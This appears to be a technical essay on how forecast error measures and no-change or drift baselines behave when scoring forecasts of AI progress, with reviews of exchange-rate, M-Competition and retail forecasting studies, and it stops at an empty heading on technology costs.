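Kolassa (2020), in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, argues that there is no single best forecast until an error measure has been chosen. The commentary *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) illustrates this with a skewed distribution whose mean is 2 and median 1.678, but whose MAPE-optimal forecast is 0.693. If the revenues of two companies each followed this distribution independently, their separate MAPE-optimal forecasts would add up to 1.386, but the MAPE-optimal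 forecast of their combined revenue would be 2.674, almost twice as much.

Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance either which error measure will determine their scores or which summary of their beliefs to submit, such as the mean or the median. If they are told which summary to submit, the scorer must use an error measure that this summary minimises. A survey that asks experts for their median forecasts should not rank them by MAPE, because an expert who reported their medians could lose to one who reported numbers below theirs.

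### Scales without a real zero

A percentage error also requires a ratio scale, one on which "twice as much" has a meaning, such as dollars or minutes. Celsius is not a ratio scale. Its zero is the freezing point of water, so 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same limitation. Epoch AI describes the index's absolute values as meaningless by themselves, and only differences between scores can be interpreted. Scores rose from 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, so a no-change forecast made at GPT-5's release would have missed by 17 points. That is 10% of 167, but the low percentage isn't evidence of accuracy because it depends on the index's absolute value.

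Epoch AI could have subtracted 130 from every score, or added 1,000, without changing the difference between any two scores. The table applies these changes to the no-change forecast and to a hypothetical forecast of 164 on the current scale.

| Score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra | No-change percentage error | Percentage error of the invented forecast | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
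| 130 (present scale) | 150 | 167 | 10.2% | 1.8% | 0.18 |
| 0 | 20 | 37 | 45.9% | 8.1% | 0.18 |
| 1,130 | 1,150 | 1,167 | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.18 |

The relative error stays at 3/17, or 0.18, because it uses only differences. For a single target, dividing one percentage error by the other gives the same number, since both have the same denominator. Over several targets, the ratio of two MAPEs depends on where the zero is, because moving the zero changes the weight of each target, but the relative MAE stays the same.

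An arbitrary scale can also change by accident. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, Anthropic has its own version of the index and once gave the 130 points meant for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a later model of the same name, a mistake it later corrected. Such a mistake changes every model's score, and therefore every percentage error.

Seventeen points is a large change. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the no-change forecast missed more than a year of progress. When the index came out, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, 17 points is 3.4 doublings, a rise of more than tenfold. The no-change forecast would then have been about 91% below the actual value when measured in minutes, which have a real zero.

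Like the index, calendar years have an arbitrary zero. If an event happens in 2026 and a forecaster expected it in 2030, the error is 4/2026, or 0.2%. Even a forecast of 2200 would be off by less than 9%. Measuring from the date of the forecast gives a real zero, but it makes the denominator small when the event comes soon. If a forecaster said in 2025 that the event was five years away, and it was one year away, the error is 400%. Stating errors in months avoids both problems.

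A benchmark score has a real zero, because a model can answer no questions correctly, but the percentage error of a forecast depends on whether right or wrong answers are counted. If a forecaster predicts 95% and the model scores 97.6%, the forecast is off by 2.6 points, which is 2.7% of the score. The same forecast puts the model's error rate at 5% when it was actually 2.4%, so the same 2.6 points are 108% of the actual value. At the low end, a score of 25% on a test with four options per question may reflect only guessing.

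The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* goes further and argues that benchmark scores may only rank models. A small difference in score could correspond to a huge difference in ability, or the reverse. If so, even errors in percentage points measure only how well someone predicted the test results, and equal errors may reflect unequal misjudgments of ability. Forecasts of the test results can still be validly compared with a no-change forecast.

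### Repairs to the percentage error

Statisticians have proposed many replacements for the MAPE. In the table, f is the forecast and y is the actual value, both written as fractions in the last row. The results for Ann and Ben are averages over their three targets, except for the weighted MAPE, which divides the sum of the errors by the sum of the actual values.

| Measure | Formula for one target | Ann | Ben |
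|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | \|f − y\| / y | 300% | 50% |
| Symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) | \|f − y\| / ((\|f\| + \|y\|) / 2) | 55% | 67% |
| Weighted MAPE | sum of \|f − y\| / sum of y | 3.2% | 50% |
| Arctangent MAPE | arctan(\|f − y\| / y) | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Log error | \|ln(f / y)\| | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Log-odds error | \|ln(f / (1 − f)) − ln(y / (1 − y))\| | 0.78 | 1.25 |

Ann does better on three of the six measures and Ben on the other three, so the choice of repair decides the winner.

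The simplest change is to use the median percentage error instead of the mean. Ann's median is 0% and Ben's is 50%, which seems fairer, but Ann's median would still be 0% if she had predicted 90% for ARC-AGI-3.

Another option is to divide by the forecast. SAS's *Tumbling dice* (2011) lists this among the alternatives that Stephan Kolassa and Roland Martin examined in an article on percentage errors. It reverses the bias, because the error on an over-forecast can't exceed 100%. The optimal forecast for a lognormal quantity becomes the true median times exp(σ²), which is 1.62 times the median when σ = ln 2. In Gneiting's simulation, the optimist scores better on this measure than the statistician and the pessimist.

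The sMAPE divides the absolute error by the average of the forecast and the actual value. *How to Estimate Forecasting Quality*, by Kreinovich, Nguyen and Ouncharoen, derives this formula from general principles. The "symmetric" in the name is misleading, because errors of the same size can score differently. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 50 scores 67% and a forecast of 150 scores 40%. The measure is symmetric only for errors by the same factor, so a forecast of 200 also scores 67%. Goodwin and Lawton, in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric mean absolute percentage error* (1999), found that the imbalance is worst for large errors. They also found cases in which a forecast further from the actual value gets a better sMAPE.

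The sMAPE doesn't solve the problem when the actual score is 0%. Forecasts of 1% and 90% both receive the maximum error of 200%, and the error for a correct forecast of 0% is undefined. Some older versions leave out the absolute values in the denominator. R-bloggers' *Errors on percentage errors* points out that the result can then be any number, positive or negative, although the researchers who used one such version gave its range as −200 to 200.

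The weighted MAPE is undefined only if all the actual values are zero. It equals the MAE divided by the average actual value, so the two measures rank forecasters identically on any fixed set of targets. It therefore can't combine targets measured in dollars with targets measured in minutes, and on a fast-growing series the latest values dominate. If the actual values are 300, 900 and 2,700, a 50% miss on the first adds 3.8 percentage points to the weighted MAPE, while a 50% miss on the last adds 34.6. An investor may want this weighting, but the score depends little on the early forecasts.

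The arctangent MAPE limits each error to π/2, or 1.57. This keeps Ann's one bad percentage from overwhelming the average, though Ben still wins narrowly. The error for an over-forecast can be up to twice the largest possible error for an under-forecast, which is arctan(1), or 0.79. When the actual value is zero, every positive forecast gets the maximum error and the error for a correct forecast is undefined, as with the sMAPE.

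For revenue and time horizons, the log error is usually a better choice. A forecast that is off by a factor of 3 scores ln 3, or 1.10, whether it is too high or too low. The median of y minimises the expected absolute log error, so a forecaster has no reason to report a higher or lower number. The log error also works well with a no-change comparison. If a time horizon rises tenfold, the no-change forecast has a log error of 2.30. A forecast that is wrong by a factor of 2 has a log error of 0.69, which is 0.30 times the no-change error.

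Hewamalage and colleagues caution that taking logarithms greatly reduces the weight of errors on exponentially growing series. Missing $3 billion of revenue by half then counts no more than missing $3 million by half, which may not suit someone who is budgeting in dollars.

The log error is infinite if either the forecast or the actual value is zero. A common fix is to add 1 to both, but the result then depends on the units. If Ann forecasts 5% and the actual value is 0.5%, the log error is ln(5/0.5) = 2.30. Adding 1 to the percentages gives ln(6/1.5) = 1.39. Adding 1 to the same values written as fractions gives ln(1.05/1.005) = 0.04, which is almost no error for a tenfold miss. West describes a different fix that changes nothing when the actual value is positive and applies a separate penalty when it is zero. In one version, the penalty equals the forecast. This makes sense for counts of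 items sold, but for a benchmark the penalty again depends on whether a 5% forecast is written as 5 or 0.05.

Log-odds suit quantities with both a floor and a ceiling, such as benchmark scores. The odds are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. For the actual score of 97.6% and the forecast of 95%, the odds are 40.7 and 19, and their logarithms differ by 0.76. This difference is the same whether the success rate or the error rate is scored, whereas the percentage error is 2.7% for the success rate and 108% for the error rate. The same 2.6-point error in the middle of the scale, from 50% to 52.6%, is only 0.10 in log-odds.

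The Epoch Capabilities Index provides a reason to measure errors this way. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, the index links each benchmark score to a model's capability through an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. With the standard logistic curve,

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

log-odds of the score = slope × (capability − difficulty)

Subtracting the forecast log-odds from the actual log-odds cancels the difficulty, which is fixed for a given benchmark, and leaves the slope times the error in capability. Dividing by the slope therefore puts errors on different benchmarks into the same units, provided the curve fits.

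The fit is least certain near 0% and 100%, where log-odds errors are largest. On a test of 40 questions, getting 39 right instead of 38 changes the log-odds by 0.72, so a single faulty question could account for most of an error like the 0.76 above. Scores of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds. An evaluator can make them finite by adding half a question to both the right and wrong counts, which turns 0 out of 40 into log-odds of −4.4. But adding a tenth of a question gives −6.0, and no data can show which is correct.

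### When the MASE has a zero denominator

The MASE depends only on differences, so it works on scales without a true zero and when actual values are zero. It fails when the past values are all the same. Suppose four successive leading models all scored 0% on a hard benchmark. The average past change is zero, and so is the denominator of the MASE. If the next model scores 12% and the forecast was 5%, the MASE is 7/0, which is infinite. A perfect forecast of 12% would give 0/0. Hewamalage and colleagues consider this problem rare in ordinary business data. It is a more serious risk for AI benchmarks, whose designers often choose tasks that current models can't do, and it returns once every new model scores 100%.

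When past scores have barely changed, the MASE is finite but useless. If the fourth model had scored 0.5%, the three past changes would be 0, 0 and 0.5, which average 0.17. The forecast of 5% would then have a MASE of 42. The no-change forecast would have missed by 11.5 points and had a MASE of 69, so the forecast's error relative to no change would be 0.61.

Calculating the relative error directly also works in the first case, where the past was completely flat. The no-change forecast of 0% misses by 12 points and the 5% forecast misses by 7, so the relative error is 7/12, or 0.58. The calculation fails only if the benchmark also stays at 0% in the new period. The no-change forecast is then exactly right and the 5% forecast is off by 5 points, but the relative error is undefined because its denominator is zero.

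An evaluator with several benchmarks can include one that did not move by adding up the errors before dividing. Suppose three benchmarks move by 0, 10 and 20 points, and a forecaster misses them by 5, 4 and 6. The combined relative error is 15/30, or 0.5, which counts the 5-point miss on the flat benchmark. The errors can be added because they are all in percentage points, but the benchmark with the largest change contributes most to the denominator.

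## The no-change baseline when a series grows

Charts of AI progress usually track the frontier, the best result any model has achieved so far. A new model that scores below the leader doesn't change the record, so the series can fall only if the scorers correct a mistake or replace the questions with a new version. Otherwise, a no-change forecast of the series is either exactly right or too low.

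The steps of a random walk average zero, so the errors of the no-change forecast cancel out in the long run. The steps of a record average more than zero as long as someone might break it, so the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is always above the last value. When the lead time is short, the no-change forecast can still have the smallest expected absolute error, which the median minimizes. If the chance of a new record by next week is less than 50%, the median forecast for next week is today's record.

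### How far the no-change forecast falls behind

If a quantity stands at y today and doubles every d months, it will be y × 2^(h/d) after h months, while the no-change forecast is still y. The error as a share of the actual value, and the error in doublings, are

percentage error = (y × 2^(h/d) − y) / (y × 2^(h/d)) = 1 − 2^(−h/d)

error in doublings = log2(y × 2^(h/d)) − log2(y) = h/d

Estimates of the doubling time for METR's time horizon have fallen from the original seven months. Poleg, who charts the record time horizons among 26 models, gives METR's fitted doubling time as about 188 days over the whole series and 129 days since 2023. Newsroom America's account of METR's November 2026 update puts the doubling time in the original plot at four months.

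| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | No-change error after 3 months | After 12 months | After 24 months | Doublings missed after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 26% | 70% | 91% | 1.7 |
| 188 days | 3.8-fold | 29% | 74% | 93% | 1.9 |
| 129 days | 7.1-fold | 39% | 86% | 98% | 2.8 |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 41% | 87.5% | 98% | 3.0 |

The no-change forecast's percentage error can't exceed 100% on a growing series, so it hardly changes at long lead times. With a four-month doubling time, it rises from 87.5% after one year to 98% after two, while the actual value grows from 8 to 64 times the starting value. Measured in doublings, the error grows in proportion to the lead time, from 3 to 6. On a random walk, the expected error grows only with the square root of the lead time.

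Such large errors are easy to beat. If the record is 16 hours and doubles every four months, it reaches 128 hours after a year, and the no-change forecast misses by 112 hours. Any forecast between 16 and 240 hours has a smaller error. If the error is measured in doublings instead, the range widens to between 16 and 1,024 hours.

Actual measurements in this range are too rough for a close comparison. METR's warning about values above 16 hours matters here because, if the tasks are too easy to separate the best models, the measured values may stop rising while the models keep improving. That would make the no-change forecast look better than it should. Uncertainty is large even below 16 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, whereas the no-change forecast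 would miss by 3 doublings after a year at a four-month doubling time. One such measurement could make either a trend forecast or the no-change forecast look better by chance.

### A MASE of 2.13 for half the no-change error

The MASE can make a good forecast of a growing series look bad. Suppose the past values are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, a forecaster predicts 24, and the actual value is 32.

average past step = (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) / 4 = 3.75

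MASE = |24 − 32| / 3.75 = 2.13

relative error = |24 − 32| / |16 − 32| = 0.50

The forecaster's error was half that of the no-change forecast, but its MASE is still above 1, so anyone who treats that as a failure would reject the forecast. The MASE is high because the steps in the series grow. The new step is 16, more than four times the average past step, so even the no-change forecast has a MASE of 4.27. The square-root effect of longer lead times plays no part, because the lead time here is a single step.

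A longer history makes the problem worse. The past steps add up to the last value minus the first, so if a series has doubled at every step and has n past values,

no-change MASE = last value / ((last value − first value) / (n − 1)) = (n − 1) / (1 − 2^(−(n−1)))

This gives the no-change forecast a MASE of 4.27 with five past values and 10.01 with eleven. A forecaster who always halves the no-change error would have a MASE of 2.13 in the first case and 5.00 in the second. The longer history adds small, outdated steps to the denominator here, though it would make the denominator more reliable on a random walk with steady steps.

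Taking logarithms solves this. In base 2, the past values become 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so every step is 1. The forecast becomes 4.58 and the actual value 5, so the MASE is 0.42. The no-change forecast has an error of 1 and a MASE of 1, so the forecaster's MASE now equals the relative error in logs. The base doesn't matter because changing it scales the error and the average step by the same factor.

### Choosing a scale

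A practical rule is to use the scale on which past steps have been about the same size. For time horizons, this is the logarithmic scale. METR found that an exponential curve, which is a straight line on that scale, fitted its data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. It also found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, though at different task lengths.

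Using logs also protects a forecast's score from one kind of measurement error. If all values are too high by the same factor, the factor cancels when the scorer subtracts one logarithm from another. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error in those times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. Such an error doesn't cancel if METR corrects it between the forecast and the outcome and the scorer mixes the two versions. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months of progress at a four-month doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had worked on the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time.

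Some scales already work like a logarithm. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which they fitted to 1,324 scores of 179 AI models. On its original scale, the capability of the best models rose in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year. They also compared capability with METR's measurements and obtained

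time horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

A gain of 0.55 units in the capability index therefore multiplies the time horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, whatever the starting level. Since equal gains in the index multiply the horizon by equal factors, there is no reason to take the logarithm of the index as well.

For benchmark scores and success rates, log-odds are the better choice. If capability rises in a straight line, so do the log-odds, while the score follows an S-curve. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October 2026, the company's coding agents went from completing 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours to completing 46%. On tasks of four to eight hours, they went from 13% to 35%. The gains are almost the same in percentage points, 23 and 22. In log-odds they are 1.05 and 1.28, so the agents improved more on the longer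 tasks.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that none of these scales necessarily measures ability in equal units. A baseline only requires past steps regular enough to extend, but uneven units can still make it inaccurate. For example, a growth rate fitted between 2 and 30 minutes, where Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder, would be too high for later years.

### A ladder of baselines

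The baselines below assume equally spaced past values y(1) to y(T) and a lead time of h steps. For the S-curve, y is a score written as a fraction, and L = ln(y / (1 − y)) is its log-odds.

no-change = y(T)

drift = y(T) + h × (y(T) − y(1)) / (T − 1)

drift in logs = y(T) × (y(T) / y(1))^(h / (T − 1))

S-curve = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z = L(T) + h × (L(T) − L(1)) / (T − 1)

The drift baseline adds the average past step to the latest value. Drift in logs, which researchers also use for technology costs, multiplies the latest value by the average past growth factor. The S-curve adds the average past step in log-odds and converts the result back to a score. All three depend only on the first and last values. A line fitted through every point is less sensitive to an odd value at either end, but it may miss the latest value.

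In the doubling example, the drift baseline predicts 19.75 and misses by 12.25, while drift in logs predicts exactly 32. The forecast of 24 is more accurate than no-change and drift but less accurate than drift in logs.

| Baseline | What beating it repeatedly would show |
|---|---|
| No-change | The forecaster expected movement in the right direction and did not overshoot too far |
| Drift | The forecaster knew when steps would be larger or smaller than in the past |
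| Drift in logs | The forecaster anticipated changes in the growth rate |
| S-curve | The forecaster anticipated departures from the usual path of a bounded score, such as a sudden jump or an early plateau |

OpenAI's success rate on tasks that take two to four hours shows how far the baselines can diverge. Two measurements are too few for a serious forecast, but they are enough to calculate each baseline in seven-month steps.

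| Date | No-change | Drift | Drift in logs | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2027 | 46% | 69% | 92% | 71% |
| December 2027 | 46% | 92% | 184% | 87% |
| July 2028 | 46% | 115% | 368% | 95% |

The drift and S-curve forecasts are close in the first row. By the last row, every forecast except no-change and the S-curve exceeds 100%, which is impossible. An evaluator could cap those forecasts at 100%, but that would mean predicting that agents never fail.

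The S-curve's weakness is that someone has to choose its limits. As Ho and colleagues point out, faulty questions can keep the highest possible score below 100%, and guessing can keep the lowest above zero. The log-odds then become ln((y − floor) / (ceiling − y)). If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the ceiling would be 80%, and the S-curve would give 66% for May 2027 and 78% for July 2028, which are 5 and 17 points below the figures in the table.

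Checking the questions is a safer way to set the ceiling than estimating it from early scores. The lower part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different ceilings. METR gives this and the lack of any sign that growth is slowing as reasons for not fitting an S-curve to time horizons. Scores near the floor cause a similar problem. Ho and colleagues think their model probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks on which most AI models score close to zero, which would make a forecast based on that difficulty too low.

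### Which past growth rate to use

Every baseline that extrapolates past growth depends on how much of the past it uses, and the choice of period can determine whether a forecaster beats it. Starting from 16 hours, the 188-day doubling time gives about 61 hours a year later, and the 129-day doubling time gives about 114. If the actual value is 100 hours, a forecast of 80 beats the first baseline and loses to the second. Evaluators therefore need to choose the period before they know the outcome.

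Recent data can give the baseline a better growth rate, but an apparent change in the rate may not be real. Ho and colleagues found that progress at the frontier sped up around April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. A straight line fitted to the data available in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year, probably because reasoning models arrived. But when they applied their detection method to simulated data with no acceleration, it found one 38% of the time on average, so a baseline that adopted a new rate at every apparent break would often be following noise.

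An outdated growth rate may still do much better than no growth. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on METR's review of internal data at the AI company Anthropic. Since October 2025, Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. For every 1.9 points of actual progress, a drift baseline at the old rate would have predicted 1 point and missed by 0.9. Its relative error is 0.9/1.9, or 0.47. More generally, if a series grows at k times the rate that the baseline assumes,

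relative error of the drift baseline = |k − 1| / k

The drift baseline has a larger error than the no-change baseline only if growth falls below half its past rate. If the drift and the errors are both calculated in logs, the doubling time would have to more than double for this to happen.

### The case for no-change and the case for drift

The no-change forecast has no fitted parameters, so an evaluator can't adjust it to make a forecaster look good or bad. It needs only one past value, and a new benchmark often has only one. It also works at zero, where logs and log-odds are undefined. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff asked AI models to design new evaluations and judged none of the results useful. With a success rate of 0%, there is no trend to extrapolate, and the no-change forecast of another 0% might be hard to beat for a while.

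The no-change baseline also does well when growth stalls or is slower than expected. The commentary *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. It estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on OpenAI's real research tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. Converting benchmark scores to METR's scale gives a figure 33 times as high. The figure for OpenAI's tasks also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than those extrapolations implied. This is a good reason not to borrow a growth rate from another series, but it is weaker evidence of a general stall, since OpenAI's success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October.

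The MAPE exaggerates how well no-change copes with the risk of a stall. Suppose a quantity will either keep doubling every four months for a year or stop growing today. Drift in logs predicts an eightfold rise, which is 700% too high if growth stops. The no-change forecast is 87.5% too low if growth continues. The two have the same expected MAPE when the chance of a stall is one in nine:

1/9 × 700% = 8/9 × 87.5% = 77.8%

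If a series will either stall or double three times, a no-change forecast has a lower expected MAPE than a forecast of three doublings whenever the chance of a stall is above one in nine. This holds even when continued growth is far more likely than a stall. If errors are measured in logs, each forecast misses by three doublings when it is wrong, so no-change does better only if a stall is more likely than not.

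The case for a drift baseline is that anyone can see from a chart that AI records are rising. In the example of the 16-hour record, a forecaster could have predicted 17 hours or 239 and still beaten no-change. Extending the past trend takes no knowledge of AI either, so a forecaster who claims such knowledge should be able to improve on it. The test is fair only if the evaluator fixes the baseline in advance, because afterward they can usually find a past period whose growth rate would have given nearly the right answer.

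An evaluator can use drift as the standard to beat and still divide by the no-change error. The no-change error is nearly always large on a fast-growing series, but a drift forecast can be exactly right, as drift in logs was in the doubling example, and dividing by its error would then mean dividing by zero. Dividing by the no-change error in that example gives 0.77 for drift, 0.50 for the forecaster and 0 for drift in logs.

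## Tests on large collections of series

Researchers have tested these measures and baselines on exchange rates, company sales and the costs of technologies. The no-change forecast was very hard to beat on exchange rates, while the costs of many technologies kept falling at roughly their past rates.

### Exchange rates

In *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) tested whether three structural models, which are equations derived from economic theory, could predict the dollar's exchange rate. They looked at its rate against the German mark, the British pound and the Japanese yen, and at its trade-weighted average against a group of currencies. The simplest model explained the exchange rate by differences between the two countries in money supply, income and interest rates. The second added expected inflation, and the third added both expected inflation and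 trade balances.

The data were monthly and ran from March 1973, when the currencies began to float, to June 1981. Meese and Rogoff estimated each model on the data up to November 1976 and made forecasts one, three, six and twelve months ahead. They then repeatedly added a month of data, estimated the model again and made new forecasts. The structural models needed future values of money supply, income and other variables. Meese and Rogoff supplied the actual values, which no real forecaster could have known, so poor forecasts of these inputs could not explain a model's failure.

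In the main comparison, no structural model had a lower RMSE than the no-change forecast at any lead time. The table comes from a variant that uses price levels instead of money supplies and incomes. Meese and Rogoff forecast the logarithm of the exchange rate, so the errors are approximately percentages.

| Exchange rate | No-change RMSE, 1 month | Best structural model, 1 month | No-change RMSE, 12 months | Best structural model, 12 months |
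|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar/mark | 3.17 | 3.31 | 12.98 | 15.25 |
| Dollar/yen | 3.70 | 3.70 | 18.31 | 20.55 |
| Dollar/pound | 2.56 | 2.57 | 9.96 | 12.28 |
| Trade-weighted dollar | 1.99 | 2.18 | 8.65 | 9.45 |

At twelve months, even the best structural model had an error 9% to 23% larger than the no-change forecast's. Methods that used only a currency's own past generally did no better. Adding drift to the random walk helped slightly with the pound at six and twelve months, but gave much worse forecasts of the yen and the trade-weighted dollar. Some variants beat the no-change forecast in some cases, as chance alone would produce among so many attempts, but not consistently across currencies and lead times.

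The test was small by later standards. All four series involve the dollar, so one surprise about the American economy affects them all, and the test period contains only four non-overlapping twelve-month spans. The small sample may be why the no-change errors at twelve months are 3.9 to 4.9 times those at one month, instead of the 3.46 times (√12) expected of a random walk with independent steps.

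The result nevertheless lasted for decades. A follow-up on data from 1973 to 1984, *Was it Real?*, found that the models did only "somewhat less badly" in the later years. Engel, Mark and West argue in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think* that beating a random walk is too strict a test. If traders already act on their expectations about the economy, the exchange rate moves mainly on news, which a forecaster can't know in advance. Even a correct model would then struggle to beat the no-change forecast. Moosa and Burns (2015) argue in *Demystifying the Meese–Rogoff Puzzle* that the result holds only for measures based on the size of the error. A trader could profit from a forecast that gets the direction right even if its average error is larger than the random walk's.

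Engel and Wu (2024), in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, found that a fairly standard model works on recent data. The model combines real interest rates, expected inflation and the trade balance with measures of global risk and demand for safe, liquid assets. It accounts for 25% to 40% of the monthly changes in the dollar against seven currencies from 1999 to 2023, but fits poorly on samples from the 1970s to the early 1990s. Engel and Wu attribute the improvement to central banks' adoption of inflation targeting, which they say made exchange rates respond more predictably to economic conditions.

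They also repeated the comparison with a random walk using the Clark–West test, and found significant explanatory power in the later periods. This is a weaker result than a lower RMSE, because the test allows for the extra error from estimating a model's coefficients. A model can therefore pass it and still forecast worse than the no-change forecast.

### How reliably each measure ranks methods

According to *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, Arnold Zellner argued in 1986 that a Bayesian method was the most accurate in the M-Competition because it had the lowest RMSE. Chatfield later undermined this claim by finding that five series dominated the RMSE rankings.

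Armstrong and Collopy then tested how much the ranking of methods depends on the sample. They divided 90 annual series from the competition into five samples of 18, and 101 quarterly series into five samples of about 20. Within each sample, they ranked 11 methods (13 for quarterly data) by each of six error measures. A reliable measure should rank the methods similarly in every sample, so they calculated the rank correlation between each pair of samples. This correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

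One of the six measures was Percent Better, the share of series on which a method beats the no-change forecast. The last column of the table covers forecasts one year ahead. It shows how many annual series each measure needs to match the statistical significance that Percent Better achieves with 18 series.

| Measure | Average rank correlation between samples | Annual series needed |
|---|---|---|
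| Percent Better | 0.70 | 18 |
| Median relative absolute error | 0.58 | 19 |
| GMRAE | 0.53 | 18 |
| MAPE | 0.50 | 49 |
| Median absolute percentage error | 0.40 | 55 |
| RMSE | 0.20 | 170 |

For forecasts eight quarters ahead, the rankings of methods by RMSE had a correlation of −0.13 between samples, so a method's rank in one sample was almost no help in predicting its rank in the next. Percent Better ranks methods consistently because it ignores the size of the errors, but this also limits what it measures. Armstrong and Collopy averaged the rankings from all six measures into a consensus. Percent Better had a correlation of only 0.69 with that consensus, compared with 0.88 to 0.90 for the percentage errors and the other two relative measures.

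Error measures agree more on how to rank forecasting methods when they are calculated over more series. With 18 annual series, the average correlation between the rankings from two measures was 0.34, and the RMSE and the median relative absolute error tended to rank methods in opposite orders. With all 90 series, the average correlation rose to 0.68. A contest between AI forecasters on 18 benchmarks could therefore have a different winner under each measure.

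The good results for relative errors depend on limiting extreme values. Armstrong and Collopy replaced every relative error below 0.01 with 0.01 and every one above 10 with 10. About 2% of the annual and 4% of the quarterly one-step errors fell outside those limits. Without the upper limit, one infinite relative error would have made a method's GMRAE infinite.

### The total and its parts

Evaluators also choose which series to score. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, studied 67 months of transactions, up to July 2026, at their employer, Field Nation, a marketplace where businesses hire technicians. They compared 24 methods for forecasting the monthly data, including neural networks and large pretrained forecasting models, and used a plain seasonal no-change forecast as a reference. The firm's production baseline takes the value from the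 same month last year and adjusts it for recent momentum.

On the market total, the production baseline ranked second of 19 methods, and none was significantly better. But on 1,887 individual customers, it ranked 23rd of 25, and 19 methods were significantly better.

These rankings differed in several ways. Some methods need many series to learn from, so Islam and Mohammed could not run them on a single total. They forecast the total from 22 starting dates and the customers' series from 8. They ranked methods by weighted MAPE on the total and by root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) on the customers' series. The RMSSE is like the MASE but uses root mean squared errors in both the numerator and denominator.

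Scoring individual customers instead of the total caused most of the baseline's fall in rank. When Islam and Mohammed used the same 19 methods and 8 dates for both, the baseline still ranked second on the total and 17th on the customers. The error measure did not explain the fall either, since ranking the total by RMSSE raised the baseline to first. Large customers count for more in the total, but weighting customers by their volume only raised the baseline from 23rd to 20th.

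Many of the rises and falls in individual customers' purchases cancel out in the total. In a typical month, the total changes by 7% and the median customer's purchases by 32%. Last year's figure is a good guide to the total, but for a single customer it repeats whatever was unusual about that month. When Islam and Mohammed split the customers into only five groups by size, this baseline fell from second to 14th of 19 by weighted MAPE.

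A capability index that combines many benchmarks may be smoother than its components for the same reason. A forecaster might beat a baseline on the individual benchmarks but not on the index, or the reverse.

A score of 1 is also an unreliable threshold for scaled errors, because the seasonal no-change forecast itself has a mean RMSSE of 1.10 and a mean MASE of 1.24 on the customers. Islam and Mohammed nevertheless describe a score below 1 as a win over that forecast. The production baseline's RMSSE of 1.09 is slightly better than the seasonal forecast's, even though it exceeds 1. TimesFM 2.5, a pretrained model from Google, has an RMSSE of 0.83 and a MASE of 0.93. Dividing these by the seasonal forecast's scores gives 0.76 and 0.75, so its errors are about a quarter lower by either measure.

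The firm chooses three methods for each customer by past accuracy and averages their forecasts. After a correction, this averaged forecast had an RMSSE 23.5% lower than the production baseline's. Islam and Mohammed had first found it worse than always using the baseline because they divided its root mean squared error by the reference's mean absolute error instead of the reference's root mean squared error, which is larger. This inflated its score relative to its competitors, which they had scaled correctly.

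The Diebold–Mariano test used 126 errors for the total and 66,068 for the customers. With 66,068 errors, even small differences can be significant. Errors for different customers in the same month are also not independent, because one shock can affect thousands of customers. Islam and Mohammed therefore averaged the differences within each month and repeated the test on the 25 monthly averages. All 19 methods remained significantly better than the baseline.

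The marketplace data are private, so outsiders can't check the main result, and Islam and Mohammed work for the company. But they also ran a smaller version of the test on public data from the M5 competition, which contains Walmart sales for 30,490 item-store combinations. A similar baseline ranked first of seven methods on the total and last on the individual series, where all six other methods were significantly better. On 304 series of Australian tourism, which are smoother, the baseline again ranked first of seven on the total and last on the individual series, but only one other method was significantly better there.

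Sophisticated methods do not always gain most on individual series. Islam and Mohammed note that the leading entries in the M5 competition beat its benchmarks by the widest margin on the totals and by only a few percent on individual items. Those entries included much stronger methods than the seven in the replication.

A ranking of single-number forecasts may not apply to forecasts of a range. Islam and Mohammed also scored prediction intervals with a measure from the earlier M4 competition, which penalises wide intervals and outcomes that fall outside them. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.39 on Field Nation's data but 0.89 on the M5 data, so the disagreement may be specific to the company's data and methods.

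### Technology costs

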